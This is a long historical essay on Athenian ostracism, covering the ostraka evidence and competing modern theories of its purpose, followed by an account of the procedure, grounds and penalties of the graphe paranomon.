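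Common themes in these remarks are fear of treason and of Persia, and contempt for the man's character or relatives. None of Osborne's examples accuses anyone of wanting to be tyrant. But voters who added an insult are not a fair sample, and the other ninety-nine in a hundred gave no reason.

The Kerameikos catalogue has more than a hundred names, and five men account for about 85 per cent of the ballots. Callias son of Cratius has 733 ballots but is hardly known from any other source. Many others have one or two ballots each. Terthreus son of Nestor has one, and five voters named Xanthias, one of them describing him as a lyre-player. These votes may have been private grudges or jokes, or the men may have mattered at the time in ways no writer recorded.

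Some voters wrote "Hunger" on their ballots. Seven of these ballots come from the Kerameikos, and Sickinger reports another from the Agora that is at least ten years older. Nobody knows whether they were serious protests about food or whether Hunger was someone's nickname.

Brenne found that the sherds included pieces of wine jars, mixing bowls, roof tiles and water pipes, and that a few were already centuries old when voters used them. The smallest complete ballots are under five centimetres long, and the largest are much bigger. Voters made corrections on 886 ballots. Osborne sees all this as a sign that ordinary citizens took the vote seriously and mostly wrote their own ballots.

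### The ballots in the well

A find from the north slope of the Acropolis suggests that voting was less spontaneous. In *Excavations on the North Slope of the Acropolis, 1937*, Broneer (1938) published about 190 ostraka from a well, all against Themistocles, and attributed the handwriting to fourteen people. *Ostrakon of Themistokles Neokleos*, the American School of Classical Studies (ASCSA) record of one of these ballots, describes the base of a black-glazed cup, 7.4 centimetres across, in the writing of "hand A". Osborne notes that the historian Anna Missiou has disputed the figure of fourteen, but Brenne agrees that a small group wrote the ballots. Most of the sherds were waste from a single pottery workshop. Brenne concludes that the writers prepared them before a vote and that nobody handed them in.

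The usual explanation is that enemies of Themistocles made these ballots to give to voters. The interval between the two votes left time for this, and a man who could not write would have found a finished ballot useful. Another theory is that traders made them to sell to anyone who wanted to save trouble, and threw out the ones they could not sell.

The ballots all have the same name, which suggests a campaign rather than a trader, who would presumably have stocked other names too. But this is not conclusive. Themistocles was a leading target for well over a decade, with 65 of Sickinger's 277 ballots and the second-highest total in 471, so a trader could have made ballots against him in bulk and kept them separately.

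Other ballots also show signs of preparation. Somebody painted a ballot against Menon in glaze and fired it in a kiln, and somebody else made one the same way against Callixenus, a target in the 480s. Ten more ballots against Menon, from similar pottery and with similar writing, seem to have been thrown away together. In some cases, one person appears to have written different names on pieces of the same pot. That person seems more likely to have been a trader or a helpful neighbour than a political opponent.

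Ready-made ballots, whoever made them, seem to have been a small part of the total. Brenne found about 230 Kerameikos ostraka whose writing definitely matches another ballot's, and some 300 possible cases. He warns that the real number could be much higher, because a few scratched letters are hard to compare. On the evidence so far, politicians organised against each other, but most voters wrote their own ballots or asked someone nearby. The ballots in the well never reached the Agora, so they cannot have affected the result.

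### What a deposit can prove

A single ballot proves that somebody wanted a man gone, or at least prepared to vote against him. A group of matching ballots can show who the rivals were in a particular year. Only a deposit as large as the great Kerameikos one can show who probably lost. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review article reports that Węcowski regards every other group as too small for this.

The vote of about 443 shows how misleading a small group of ballots can be. The Kerameikos has 123 ballots against a man called Cleippides and only 64 against Thucydides son of Melesias, mostly from that vote. Plutarch reports that Thucydides was exiled, but the ballots alone would suggest it was Cleippides. Presumably the officials or the rubbish collectors kept the sorted piles partly separate, so the ballots that ended up in one place were not a fair sample of the whole.

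The absence of ballots is even weaker evidence. Węcowski thinks that few if any ostracisms are missing from the written record, partly because nobody has found a ballot against Cleon, the most hated politician of the 420s. But Brenne can assign only three Kerameikos ballots to the last ostracism, which certainly took place, and none of them names Hyperbolus. The lack of ballots against Cleon may just mean that the rubbish from his time lies somewhere else. Węcowski's other argument, that the comic poet Aristophanes rarely mentions ostracism, is somewhat stronger, since his surviving plays begin in 425 and he seldom missed a chance to attack Cleon.

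### How many of them threatened tyranny?

Aristotle says that the Athenians ostracised friends of the tyrants for three years, and then anyone who seemed too powerful, beginning with Xanthippus. By his account, at most three of the men in the table had any connection with tyranny.

Hipparchus is the strongest case. He was a relative of the exiled ruler Hippias, whom the Persians had brought with them to Marathon three years before Hipparchus was ostracised. If the Persians had returned, he would have been a natural choice to govern Athens for them. The Athenians later condemned him for treason, which suggests that the suspicion lasted, although his failure to appear at the trial does not prove that he was guilty.

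Megacles is less convincing as a friend of the tyrants. His uncle Cleisthenes had founded the new system, and his family had spent years trying to overthrow Hippias. The family was rumoured to have signalled to the Persians at Marathon, but Herodotus, writing some fifty years later, refused to believe it. The voters of 486 may have been sincerely afraid of Megacles, but his enemies also had a strong motive to call him a friend of the tyrants. We can say nothing useful about the unnamed man ostracised in 485.

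None of the later victims is known to have tried to seize power. Themistocles and Cimon had the money and military reputation a tyrant needed, and Peisistratus had started with much the same advantages. But Cimon obeyed the order to leave when many soldiers were loyal to him, and Themistocles went quietly to Argos. Thucydides led a bloc of voters, and Damon was an adviser. The table therefore includes one man who plausibly threatened to bring back tyranny, two who might have, and two more who could have been dangerous if they had wanted to be.

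## What was ostracism for?

Historians have explained ostracism in several ways, including as a guard against tyranny, a limit on private power, and a way to settle rivalries. They are not always answering the same question. Cleisthenes' reasons for proposing the law may have been quite different from voters' reasons for using it in a particular year, and the law may also have had useful effects that nobody planned. Kuokkanen, in *Ostracism, Inner Change and the Dynamics of Reintegration in Classical Athens*, treats the remarks on the ballots as evidence of what voters cared about, but sees no direct connection between those remarks and the lawgiver's purpose.

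### A guard against tyranny

Aristotle writes in *The Athenian Constitution* that the Athenians passed the ostracism law out of suspicion of "the men in the positions of power", because Peisistratus had been a leader of the people and a general when he made himself tyrant (Rackham's English translation, in *Übersetzung Kleisthenische Reformen*, a University of Hamburg teaching text). Aristotle adds that Cleisthenes mainly wanted to banish Hipparchus, the leader of the tyrants' friends who had stayed in Athens.

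The two reasons do not fit together well. A general precaution could sit unused for years, but a law aimed at Hipparchus should have removed him promptly, and he stayed for another twenty years. The economist Tridimas (2016), in *Conflict, democracy and voter choice*, summarises Kagan's solution. On Kagan's view, Cleisthenes wanted to be able to remove the leader of the tyrants' friends because he was not strong enough to destroy the whole group, and trying to would have provoked retaliation.

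Many recent historians reject the link with tyranny. They argue mainly that Athens already had much harsher laws against anyone who tried to become a tyrant, so it did not need a mild one. They add that a would-be tyrant popular enough to be dangerous could have turned the vote against somebody else. Sara Forsdyke makes both arguments. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy* (2006), a largely admiring review of her book, replies that the older laws were no use until somebody had made an attempt, while the Athenians could ostracise a man who was merely prominent and controversial. It adds that in a city without political parties, even the most influential politician would have had trouble steering thousands of voters towards the man he wanted ostracised.

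These replies show that ostracism could have been useful against a future tyrant. There is less evidence that fifth-century voters thought of it that way. Salamanca notes that no source from that century explicitly connects ostracism with tyranny. The closest evidence may be two ballots that mention Megacles' "new hair". Kuokkanen points out that Herodotus uses a phrase about growing long hair to describe Cylon, who tried to seize Athens in the seventh century. But long hair was also a fashion among the rich, so the two voters may only have thought that Megacles looked ridiculous. Plutarch believed that the citizens who exiled Aristides envied his reputation and called their envy a fear of tyranny, though he had no better access to their motives than we do.

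At most the first three exiles had any link with the tyrants. But Aristotle could still be right about why Cleisthenes proposed the law, since people often keep using a law after the original danger has passed.

### A limit on independent power

Kirshner's explanation covers more of the cases. He calls the Athenian system "antimonopolistic". Anyone could oppose the current leaders and their policies, but the system discouraged anyone from holding political power that did not come from the people. The new tribes and the choice of councillors by lot made it harder to turn money and family connections into influence. Ostracism removed men who gained such influence anyway. Aristotle partly supports this in the *Politics*, where he describes democracies as ostracising men who stood out for their wealth, the number of their friends or some other political influence.

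Kirshner contrasts ostracism with the way some modern states ban parties for their beliefs. The Athenians exiled the democrat Themistocles, tolerated many critics of democracy, and did not punish the supporters of the men they ostracised. If they had been trying to suppress dangerous opinions, they would presumably have chosen different men and punished their followers too.

Some of the ballots fit this theory. Kuokkanen describes several that complain about Megacles' horse-breeding, a very expensive pastime, and one that calls him "silver-loving". But these voters may have objected to the display of wealth more than to any influence it brought him.

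Themistocles and Cimon fit the theory well because they had private fortunes. Thucydides son of Melesias is harder to fit, because it is not obvious why the support of an organised group of citizens should count as power independent of the people. Kirshner thinks such organisation went against the spirit of Cleisthenes' reforms, but warns against relying too much on the case. Aristides and Damon also seem hard to fit, since Aristides was chiefly known for his honesty and Damon for giving advice.

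Kirshner accepts that voters sometimes misused ostracism, but he argues that this doesn't show what it was for. He compares the voters to a prosecutor who seeks an indictment on weak evidence, whose conduct doesn't show that prosecutors were given their powers to pursue the innocent. The comparison is fair, but it makes his theory hard to test. Only ten cases are certain, and we know little about several of them, so a historian who sets aside those that don't fit as misuse has little evidence left.

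### A choice between rival leaders

Some historians think the Athenians used ostracism to choose between leaders whose policies were incompatible. Athens had no general election that could remove one of them from power. If two men had similar support, the Assembly might back one this month and the other the next, and nothing stopped the loser from raising the same issue again. Exiling one of them for ten years would settle the dispute. Cartledge suggests that a modern equivalent would be giving the public a direct say in leadership deadlocks within the major parties.

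The best example of an ostracism during a policy dispute is the exile of Aristides in 482. The Athenians had just found new deposits of silver. Themistocles wanted to spend the money on warships, and Aristides objected. The historian Martin Ostwald, whom Tridimas quotes, argued that Themistocles could not have carried out his naval policy against constant opposition from so strong a rival. Plutarch has Aristides say, after blocking one of Themistocles' proposals, that Athens would not be safe until it got rid of them both. Cimon and Thucydides were also exiled during policy disputes.

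The vote of 471 is harder to explain on this view. A contest between two policies should produce two main names, but about a third of the ballots from the Kerameikos, most of which come from that vote, name neither Megacles nor Themistocles. Nobody knows what policy Megacles stood for at the time.

Forsdyke objects that the Assembly already existed to decide policy and did not need another procedure for it. Tridimas replies that she treats the people as a united body facing the elite, when different citizens supported different leaders. Kuokkanen repeats L. G. H. Hall's practical objection that a vote available only once a year was an odd way to resolve a sudden conflict. This is a good argument against ostracism as an emergency measure, but it is weaker against ostracism as a way to settle a long rivalry, such as the one between Pericles and Thucydides, which could wait until the winter.

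Tridimas also approaches the question with public choice theory, which uses economic methods to study political decisions. He assumes that Cleisthenes was out for himself and asks why such a man would replace violent struggle with voting and ostracism. Let *Y* be a leader's private income and *R* the rewards he would get from power. In a violent contest he wins with probability *P*. Fighting costs him a share *g* of his income, and the conflict destroys a share *d* of everything. If he loses, he loses all his income. His expected payoff is:

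*P*(1 − *d*)(*R* + *Y*) − *gY*

In peaceful politics he escapes ostracism with probability *F* and wins in the Assembly with probability *Q*. Campaigning costs a share *x* of his income, and exile, if it comes, costs a share *w*. His expected payoff is now:

*FQR* + [1 − *w*(1 − *F*) − *x*]*Y*

Suppose that *R* and *Y* are both 10, that he has an even chance of winning either kind of contest, and that either costs him a tenth of his income. Violence destroys a fifth of everything, while peaceful politics carries a 10 per cent chance of exile, which would cost him a fifth of his income. Violence is then worth 7 to him and peaceful politics 13.3. He can expect about the same rewards from power in both cases, and most of the difference arises because a man who loses a vote keeps his property.

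The model gives a sensible reason to prefer voting to fighting, but no reason to add ostracism. If the leader in the example faces no risk of exile, his payoff rises from 13.3 to 14. In the equation, ostracism only lowers his payoff, so a selfish lawgiver would choose voting without it. Tridimas says elsewhere that ostracism could break a stalemate before it led to violence, but the equation has no term for this benefit.

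His second model deals with the two votes. The Assembly decided whether to hold an ostracism, and a larger crowd in the Agora, with more people from the country, chose the victim. Tridimas places leaders and voters on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the type of leader they are or want. Suppose one leader is at 0.2 and his rival is at 0.7. The decisive voter in the Assembly, at 0.4, is closer to the first leader. The decisive voter in the Agora, at 0.5, is closer to the second and would exile the first. If the Assembly voter can foresee this, he will probably vote against holding an ostracism, even if he would like to exile the second leader.

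This is a neat explanation of why the Athenians seldom used ostracism, and it does not assume they were especially moderate. But nobody can place real Athenians on such a scale. For the explanation to hold, the Assembly would have to have expected the larger crowd to agree with it in the years that produced the five exiles of the 480s, which is possible, but nobody can check it.

### The people's control over exile

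Forsdyke (2009), in *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy* (first published in 2005), begins before the democracy, when the winners of struggles between leading families in many Greek cities drove out the losers, who found allies abroad, came back and drove out the winners. The latest such expulsion, of seven hundred families from Athens, came in 508. Forsdyke argues that when the people took power under Cleisthenes, they also took control of exile and used it much more gently, against one man at a time.

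On this view ostracism was mainly a symbol. The Assembly voted every winter on whether to hold one, which reminded the leading families that ordinary citizens could intervene in their quarrels, and it showed restraint by usually voting no. Forsdyke thinks that so many voters, over so long a period, must have had all sorts of reasons for writing a particular name, and she does not claim that they all had this symbolism in mind.

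Kirshner replies that her interpretation depends on two assumptions. One is that the Athenians must have meant ostracism as a symbol because they used it so rarely. The other is that exiling one man could not have protected the democracy from a serious threat. He says she reaches both by deduction, and he does not think they can support the whole theory.

He makes this reply in a note and does not develop it, but the record of cases supports him. An effective threat rarely has to be carried out, so we should expect rare use if ostracism was a practical deterrent. As for the second assumption, the exile of Thucydides left Pericles without a serious rival for years. Removing one man could evidently make a large difference in a city where a following depended so much on its leader.

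Kirshner's reply leaves Forsdyke's historical argument mostly intact. Mass expulsion was a common weapon before Cleisthenes, and his law offered a much less destructive alternative. The reviewer in Bryn Mawr Classical Review finds this convincing but thinks Forsdyke exaggerates the break with the past. She tends to dismiss reports of ordinary people taking part in earlier politics as later inventions, which makes the events of 508 look more unusual than they may have been. The reviewer also sees no conflict with the older explanation, because tyrannies grew out of struggles between leading men, and a law that restrained those struggles would also have made tyranny less likely.

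The symbolism is easier to find in later periods. After the Thirty banished many people in 404, democrats could contrast this with their own moderation. The voters of the 480s exiled five men in six years, so it is harder to believe that they saw themselves as restrained.

### A civic ritual

The historian Paul Kosmin focuses more on the vote than on the man ostracized. He interprets the vote, called the ostrakophoria, as a ritual in which the Athenians acted out their unity as citizens. Thousands of men came to the middle of the city and handed over humble pieces of broken pottery, some of them from the same pot.

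Salamanca and Kuokkanen extend the idea to the years after the vote. Both argue that historians have focused too much on expulsion and too little on return. Salamanca argues that the whole process taught democratic values to the community as well as to the exile. Kuokkanen thinks isolation was meant to change the exile so that he would respect the city's standards when he returned. She compares ostracism with the rules for involuntary killers, who also kept their property in exile. She also finds moral complaints on the ballots, including one that attacks Themistocles' sexual behaviour. Another ballot was cast against him "on account of honour", apparently mocking his appetite for it.

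There is little sign that anyone checked whether an exile had improved. The Athenians recalled their exiles in 481/0 because of the threat from Xerxes, not because the men had reformed, and they apparently exiled Megacles again later. The ritual interpretation also has a more general weakness, because any large public ceremony may bring people together, whatever its purpose. The interpretation describes well what taking part may have felt like, but the Athenians already had festivals for celebrating their unity, so it does not explain why ostracism sent a man away for ten years.

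### Węcowski's prisoner's dilemma

Węcowski concentrates on the politicians who risked being ostracized. He argues that Cleisthenes designed ostracism to force them to compromise, and he uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain how. This is a problem from game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose) in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

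An Athenian leader faced a similar temptation. He could push for an ostrakophoria, hoping to remove a rival, but the voters might exile him instead. If none of the leading men pushed for one, they could all stay in Athens and share influence. According to Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Węcowski thinks this gave them a strong incentive to follow an informal code of conduct. The weeks between the two votes also matter to his theory. Classics for All reports that he considers how politicians could have used them to make deals and avoid exile, and that he regards his study of the whole two-stage procedure as his book's main novelty.

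In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each player does better by betraying the other. Węcowski therefore relies on the work of Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who studied games in which the same players meet repeatedly. A player who expects to meet his opponent again may cooperate now to avoid retaliation later. The Assembly's yearly question put Athenian leaders in this kind of repeated game.

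An invented example shows what must be true for the theory to work. Two leaders each value a share of the leadership at 3, sole leadership at 5 and exile at 0. If neither calls for an ostracism, both stay and get 3. If either calls for one, the Assembly agrees and one of the two goes into exile. When both call, each has an even chance of avoiding exile, so each can expect 2.5. When only one calls, he has a head start and avoids exile with probability *p*, so he can expect 5*p* and his rival 5(1 − *p*).

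| Lone caller's chance of surviving | Neither calls | Lone caller expects | His rival expects | Both call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 each | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 each |
| 0.55 | 3 each | 2.75 | 2.25 | 2.5 each |

With *p* at 0.7, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival keeps quiet, a leader gets 3.5 by calling and 3 by keeping quiet too. If the rival calls, the leader gets 2.5 by calling and 1.5 by keeping quiet. So the leader does better by calling either way. The rival reasons the same way, so both call and expect 2.5 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept quiet.

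With *p* at 0.55, a leader who calls alone expects 2.75, which is less than the 3 he already has, so he has no reason to call as long as he trusts his rival to keep quiet. If he thinks the rival is about to call, he should call too, because 2.5 is better than 2.25. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both men are content to do nothing as long as each is sure the other will do the same.

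With these payoffs, a leader who alone calls for an ostracism gains only if *p* is above 0.6, and the leaders then face a true prisoner's dilemma. If *p* falls below 0.5, perhaps because voters resent the man who started the trouble, calling for one is a mistake whatever the rival does.

No source records how large the advantage was. A man who planned ahead could get ballots ready, as somebody seems to have done against Themistocles. But the first vote named nobody, and the rival then had about two months to rally his friends. A small advantage seems more likely, so the assurance game is probably the better model.

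This would change Węcowski's argument but not refute it. Leaders could still have restrained themselves because they feared an unpredictable vote, and he would not need Axelrod's repeated game to explain why. That would improve the argument, because the repeated game relies on retaliation, and a man in exile could not push for an ostracism the following winter. He had to hope that his friends would do it for him. An assurance game may also explain why ostracisms tended to come close together. Once one leader had pushed for an ostracism, the others had less reason to trust each other and more reason to seek one before a rival did.

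Both versions leave out the ordinary citizens. Even if the leaders agreed to keep quiet, the Assembly could still vote to hold an ostracism, because it voted on the question every year without anyone having to propose it. Węcowski therefore has to assume that the leading politicians usually had enough influence over the first vote to prevent this.

Węcowski regards the small number of ostracisms as a sign that the system worked, and treats the 480s as an unusually turbulent exception. But Tridimas and Forsdyke also expect few ostracisms, Tridimas because the Assembly could not trust the larger crowd and Forsdyke because the people were showing restraint, so we cannot tell from the low number which of them is right. Evidence of leaders making deals between the two votes would support Węcowski much more strongly, but there is very little beyond the suspicious circumstances of the last ostracism.

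The reviewer in Bryn Mawr Classical Review makes the more basic objection that even if Węcowski is right about how ostracism worked, this does not prove that Cleisthenes designed it to work that way. Cleisthenes may have had a short-term aim, such as getting rid of Isagoras, and events may have made that aim irrelevant. The reviewer does not think Węcowski has shown that his explanation is more likely than not. Tridimas similarly thinks that the law's author did not intend its later uses.

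### The twenty years without an ostracism

Any account of Cleisthenes' purpose must also explain the twenty-year gap between his reforms and the exile of Hipparchus. Węcowski thinks the reforms were not complete until 501/0, when the councillors first took their new oath. If the law on ostracism was one of the later reforms, the gap may have been somewhat shorter.

Forsdyke points out that the gap looks less strange given how rare ostracism was later. Five cases are certain in the roughly sixty-five years after the 480s, or about one every thirteen years. If ostracisms had happened at random at that rate, the chance of going twenty years without one would have been about one in five. But according to Bryn Mawr Classical Review, her argument works only if the surviving list is more or less complete. The probable and doubtful cases bring the total to nine, which lowers the chance of such a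 gap to about one in twenty. These figures are crude, since ostracisms clearly did not happen at random, but they suggest that the gap is unusual rather than incredible.

Węcowski argues that the law was working all along, because the yearly question of whether to hold an ostracism was enough to make politicians behave. The reviewer in Classics for All doubts that this will satisfy everyone, and it doesn't explain the sudden run of exiles in the 480s. If the threat had kept rivals in order for twenty years, something must have weakened it.

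Marathon is the most obvious explanation for why the Athenians first used ostracism when they did. Besides giving the people confidence, the battle probably changed how they saw the tyrants' friends. Before 490, they could regard Hipparchus as a harmless survivor of the old regime, but this was harder once Hippias had come back with the Persians. The switch to choosing archons by lot, a year after the first ostracism, suggests a wider change in how much the Athenians trusted prominent men. The voters who exiled Hipparchus may have been applying the law as Cleisthenes had hoped, but it is at least as likely that they were using it in a situation he had not foreseen.

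## How did a graphe paranomon work?

Unlike an ostracism, a graphe paranomon always concerned one proposal and the man who made it. No law setting out the procedure survives, and Yunis (1988), in *Law, Politics, and the Graphe Paranomon in Fourth-Century Athens*, thinks there may never have been one. Giannadaki (2014), in *The Time Limit (Prothesmia) in the Graphe Paranomon*, thinks there must have been, partly because the Athenians disliked prosecuting anyone who had broken no written law. Most of what we know about the procedure comes from court speeches by men trying to win their cases.

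### From the oath to the verdict

In 349 or 348 Philip of Macedon was attacking Olynthus, in northern Greece, and the Athenians were debating whether to help the city. They had surplus revenue that could go either to the military fund or to the theoric fund, which paid for citizens to attend festivals. Demosthenes wanted to spend the money on the war, but he avoided making a formal motion, so a prosecutor had nothing to attack. In one speech to the Assembly he imagined a listener asking whether he was moving to assign the money to the military fund, and answered that he certainly was not.

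Apollodorus, then a member of the Council, took the risk and moved that the Assembly should decide which fund got the surplus. The Council approved this, and the Assembly chose the military fund. According to Theomnestus, a relative of Apollodorus, no one voted against it. Stephanus, a bitter enemy of Apollodorus at least in later years, then prosecuted him.

Any citizen with full rights could bring a *graphe paranomon*. He began by swearing an oath, the *hypomosia*, that he would prosecute the proposal as unlawful. He could swear it after the Council approved a draft, during the Assembly's debate, or after the Assembly passed the decree. The oath suspended the measure until a court ruled on it, so one man could delay a decision that thousands had voted for without first showing that he had a case.

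Next he filed a written charge with the *thesmothetai*, the six archons who arranged most public trials. According to Canevaro, in *Athenian Constitutionalism*, the charge had to name the laws that the proposal contradicted, with their texts attached. The jurors had sworn to vote only on the matter in the charge.

At least 501 jurors heard the case and decided it within a day. Aristotle's figure of 500 is a round number, and the extra juror prevented a tie. The prosecutor spoke first and the mover replied. In a straightforward case, the prosecutor displayed copies of the decree and the law side by side so that the jurors could see the conflict. They then voted by secret ballot. Yunis points out that a popular speaker had less of an advantage in court than in the Assembly, because his opponent had a guaranteed time to speak and the audience had to stay and listen.

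The jurors convicted Apollodorus, which annulled his decree. The law set no fixed penalty, so after a conviction each side proposed one in a second speech and the jurors chose between the two. Apollodorus received a heavy penalty.

The effect of an acquittal is less clear. A decree that the Assembly had already passed could take effect, and one surviving inscription seems to record such a case. Giannadaki thinks an acquittal probably enacted a draft that the prosecutor had blocked before the Assembly voted on it, because no speech mentions a further vote. She admits that this is not conclusive.

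Scholars also disagree about how long a blocked draft could survive. In a case of about 352, the prosecutor Euthycles mentioned a law that limited the Council's decrees to one year, and warned the jurors that his opponent would say the challenged proposal no longer had any force. Giannadaki accepts that drafts lapsed after a year. Harris (2019), in *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases*, replies that the law covered only orders the Council gave on its own authority. A draft awaiting the Assembly's vote was not yet in force, so it could not expire. This seems right, because two proposals to honour Demosthenes came to trial long after they were made, one after about four years and the other after about six. In the later trial, both sides assumed that an acquittal would still bring him his crown.

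### What made a decree unlawful

The most common complaint was that the decree conflicted with a law. Canevaro explains that an Athenian decree had to agree with every law in force, including those on taxes, inheritance and the running of a particular shrine. Modern constitutional courts, by contrast, usually compare new measures with a short list of basic rules.

A decree could also be unlawful because of how its proposer had got it passed. Yunis finds four cases in which the prosecutor complained that the Council had not considered the motion first. In 403, for example, Thrasybulus proposed giving citizenship to all the non-citizens who had returned with him from the port of Piraeus after the fight against the Thirty. The democratic Council had not yet been restored, so it could not have discussed the motion. Archinus prosecuted Thrasybulus on this ground and won. He may have cared more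 that the decree would have made citizens of some slaves, but the lack of a Council gave him a simple legal argument.

The third possible defect was in the mover's own standing. A man who owed money to the treasury or had worked as a prostitute had no right to make proposals. We know of two cases in which prosecutors used this argument. In one, they accused the politician Androtion of both offences, and in the other, Stephanus accused Apollodorus of being a public debtor. Hansen counts the argument as a proper legal ground, but Yunis considers it character assassination, since the prosecutors in both cases had other legal arguments. The rule was real either way, but no known case rested on it alone.

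No judge corrected a prosecutor who misstated the law. Euthycles prosecuted Aristocrates for proposing that anyone who killed Charidemus, a mercenary commander in Athenian favour, be liable to seizure anywhere in the territory of Athens's allies. In a speech that Demosthenes wrote for him, Euthycles told the jurors that this would let the captors torture the killer or extort money from him without a trial. Harris shows that the decree's term for seizure normally meant extradition, so the killer would have gone to Athens to stand trial. Euthycles also relied on the rule against laws aimed at one person, but that rule did not apply to decrees; if it had, every grant of citizenship would have been illegal.

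Historians disagree about how often prosecutors argued from general principles. Hans Julius Wolff, whose 1970 study is still the starting point, thought that prosecutors drew such principles out of particular laws and judged the decree by them. Mark Sundahl later collected the arguments based on laws that the clerk read out in court. He found that most concerned breaches of procedure or small contradictions, and that arguments from principle were much less common than Wolff had assumed.

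### Could a decree fall because it was harmful?

Near the start of his speech, Euthycles promised to prove that the decree was unlawful, that it was against the city's interests, and that Charidemus did not deserve it. Other prosecutors of honorary decrees used the same three arguments. When a decree did not honour anybody, the third did not apply, but the prosecutor could still argue that the decree would do harm.

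Hansen thinks that a prosecutor could sometimes leave out the legal argument and win by showing that the decree was bad for Athens. He relies on a later speech by the same Apollodorus, who told jurors that courts had cancelled grants of citizenship after hearing that the new citizen was unworthy. Yunis replies that Apollodorus was attacking a woman for passing herself off as a citizen, so he had good reason to stress unworthiness and keep the law vague. Apollodorus paraphrased the law on citizenship when he could have had it read out. Every prosecution speech that survives well enough to check has a separate legal argument, which comes before the others.

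Yunis also holds that the prosecutor had to show that the decree was both unlawful and harmful (or undeserved). Canevaro thinks the line Yunis draws between legal and political arguments is somewhat arbitrary. He puts more weight on how the Athenians designed the procedure, with its written charge and its oath, and warns against judging its purpose from the way politicians used it. Adriaan Lanni, another legal historian, takes the middle position that the trials mostly protected the democracy's basic rules for making laws and judging cases.

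There is good evidence that jurors cared about a decree's effects. The orator Lycurgus told jurors that in these trials they intervened only so far as the decree would harm the city. After Philip's victory at Chaeronea in 338, Hyperides carried an emergency decree to free slaves, recall exiles and restore rights to men who had lost them. His prosecutor, Aristogeiton, asked whether he had read the laws against this. Hyperides answered that he could not read them because Macedonian weapons were in the way. The jurors acquitted him.

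But this case shows jurors upholding an unlawful decree because it was useful. Evidence for Hansen's theory would have to show the opposite, that jurors struck down a lawful decree because it was harmful. The closest thing to an example comes from a man called Epichares, who claimed that a court fined his father ten talents even though the jurors thought his father's decree was lawful. Yunis finds this absurd. The jurors only voted, so nobody could know what they thought, and Epichares was trying to clear his father's name.

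Yunis is probably right about what a prosecutor had to argue, although his evidence is only a handful of speeches. Jurors gave no reasons for their votes, so we don't know what persuaded them. Athens had so many laws that a prosecutor who disliked a decree could usually find one it seemed to break. A weak legal argument may often have been enough if he also made a strong case that the decree was harmful.

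### The mover's risk

The recorded fines range from 25 drachmas to ten talents (60,000 drachmas). Giannadaki thinks a death sentence was possible in theory but very unlikely. A man who could not pay his fine became a debtor to the treasury and lost his political rights until he paid, and his heirs inherited the debt. A mover convicted three times lost his rights, however small the fines.

Some politicians avoided the risk of prosecution by paying another man to propose their decrees, but a court could still cancel the decrees.

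Giannadaki argues that a decree's proposer was personally liable for only one year. After that, a prosecutor could still challenge the decree, but the proposer no longer faced a penalty. The only source that states this rule explicitly is an ancient introduction, perhaps from the third century AD, to one of Demosthenes' speeches. The legal historian Edwin Carawan suspects that its writer took a limit that applied to laws and wrongly extended it to decrees.

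Giannadaki's best evidence against him is a story that Euthycles told in court. In about 361 a Thracian rebel called Miltocythes hoped for Athenian support, but the Assembly passed a decree whose wording alarmed him so much that he gave up. The Athenians later put their general Autocles on trial for ruining Miltocythes. By then, Euthycles said, it was too late to prosecute the man who had proposed the decree. This is strong evidence that there was a time limit. The one-year length is an inference from the rule for laws, but a reasonable one, since it would be strange to hold a man responsible for longer over a temporary decree than over a permanent law.

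The prosecutor had to file his charge within a year of the proposal, but the trial could come later. Hyperides was still liable to punishment when a court heard a case about one of his honorary decrees some four years after he proposed it. Otherwise a guilty mover could have escaped punishment by delaying the trial until the year was up. Giannadaki compares the limit to the audit of officials after their year in office, since it gave a speaker's rivals a year to call him to account.

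It is harder to say how often anyone attacked a decree after the year had passed. Apollodorus mentioned two foreigners who lost their citizenship some time after the Athenians had granted it, so a decree could evidently be cancelled after it had taken effect. But no speech from such a case survives, and there was little point in cancelling some decrees, such as an order for an execution, once officials had carried them out.

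### The prosecutor's risk

With 501 jurors, 251 votes were enough to convict the mover. A prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes, meaning 100 or fewer, paid a fine of 1,000 drachmas and was barred from bringing further cases. The fine was as much as a juror earned in 2,000 days of service.

| Votes to convict, out of 501 | Mover and decree | Prosecutor |
|---|---|---|
| 251 or more | Conviction, and the decree falls | Wins |
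| 101 to 250 | Acquittal | Loses, but pays nothing |
| 100 or fewer | Acquittal | 1,000 drachmas and a bar on further cases |

A losing prosecutor went unpunished if he received at least a fifth of the votes, so he could lose by 400 to 101 without penalty. If two courts combined to make a jury of 1,001, he needed 501 votes to win and 201 to avoid punishment. The rule therefore discouraged hopeless cases but not doubtful ones, and a politician with a loyal following could expect to reach a fifth fairly easily.

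Historians disagree about which further cases the bar covered. Hansen thinks it stopped a man only from bringing the same kind of prosecution again, while Harris argues that it stopped him from ever bringing any public prosecution again. The main evidence is a passage from Theophrastus's work on laws. The passage survives in two versions. In one, the man may not bring a graphe paranomon. In the other, found in a single manuscript, the word differs by one letter, and Harris takes it to mean a public prosecution for any unlawful act.

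Harris has stronger evidence than the difference of one letter. In another speech, Apollodorus told a jury that if he failed he would never be able to bring a public case again. Both versions of the passage also list two other kinds of prosecution, which counts against the narrower view unless Theophrastus meant that failure in each kind of case barred a man from that kind alone. The wider bar seems more likely. It would have been a serious loss for a politician who regularly fought his rivals in court, and it would have ended a professional accuser's livelihood.

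According to Theophrastus, a prosecutor who filed a charge and then dropped it faced a similar penalty, but he could still delay the case. Euthycles admitted that he and his fellow prosecutors had delayed theirs, and Aristocrates' proposal stayed suspended in the meantime.

### When did it begin?

The earliest case with a firm date comes from 415. Leogoras, the father of the orator Andocides, prosecuted Speusippus for proposing a decree about people accused of profaning the Mysteries, the secret rites of the goddess Demeter. Leogoras was one of the accused, so he was also protecting himself.

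Some historians have dated the procedure much earlier. A. H. M. Jones suggested that the Athenians introduced it in 462/1, when Ephialtes' reform of the Areopagus left the city without a guardian of its laws. Giannadaki objects that nobody mentions a case for nearly fifty years afterwards, which would be odd for a procedure that soon became notorious. Wolff preferred a date between 427 and 415 and suggested that the general Nicias was the procedure's author. P. J. Rhodes also thought it was still new in 415.

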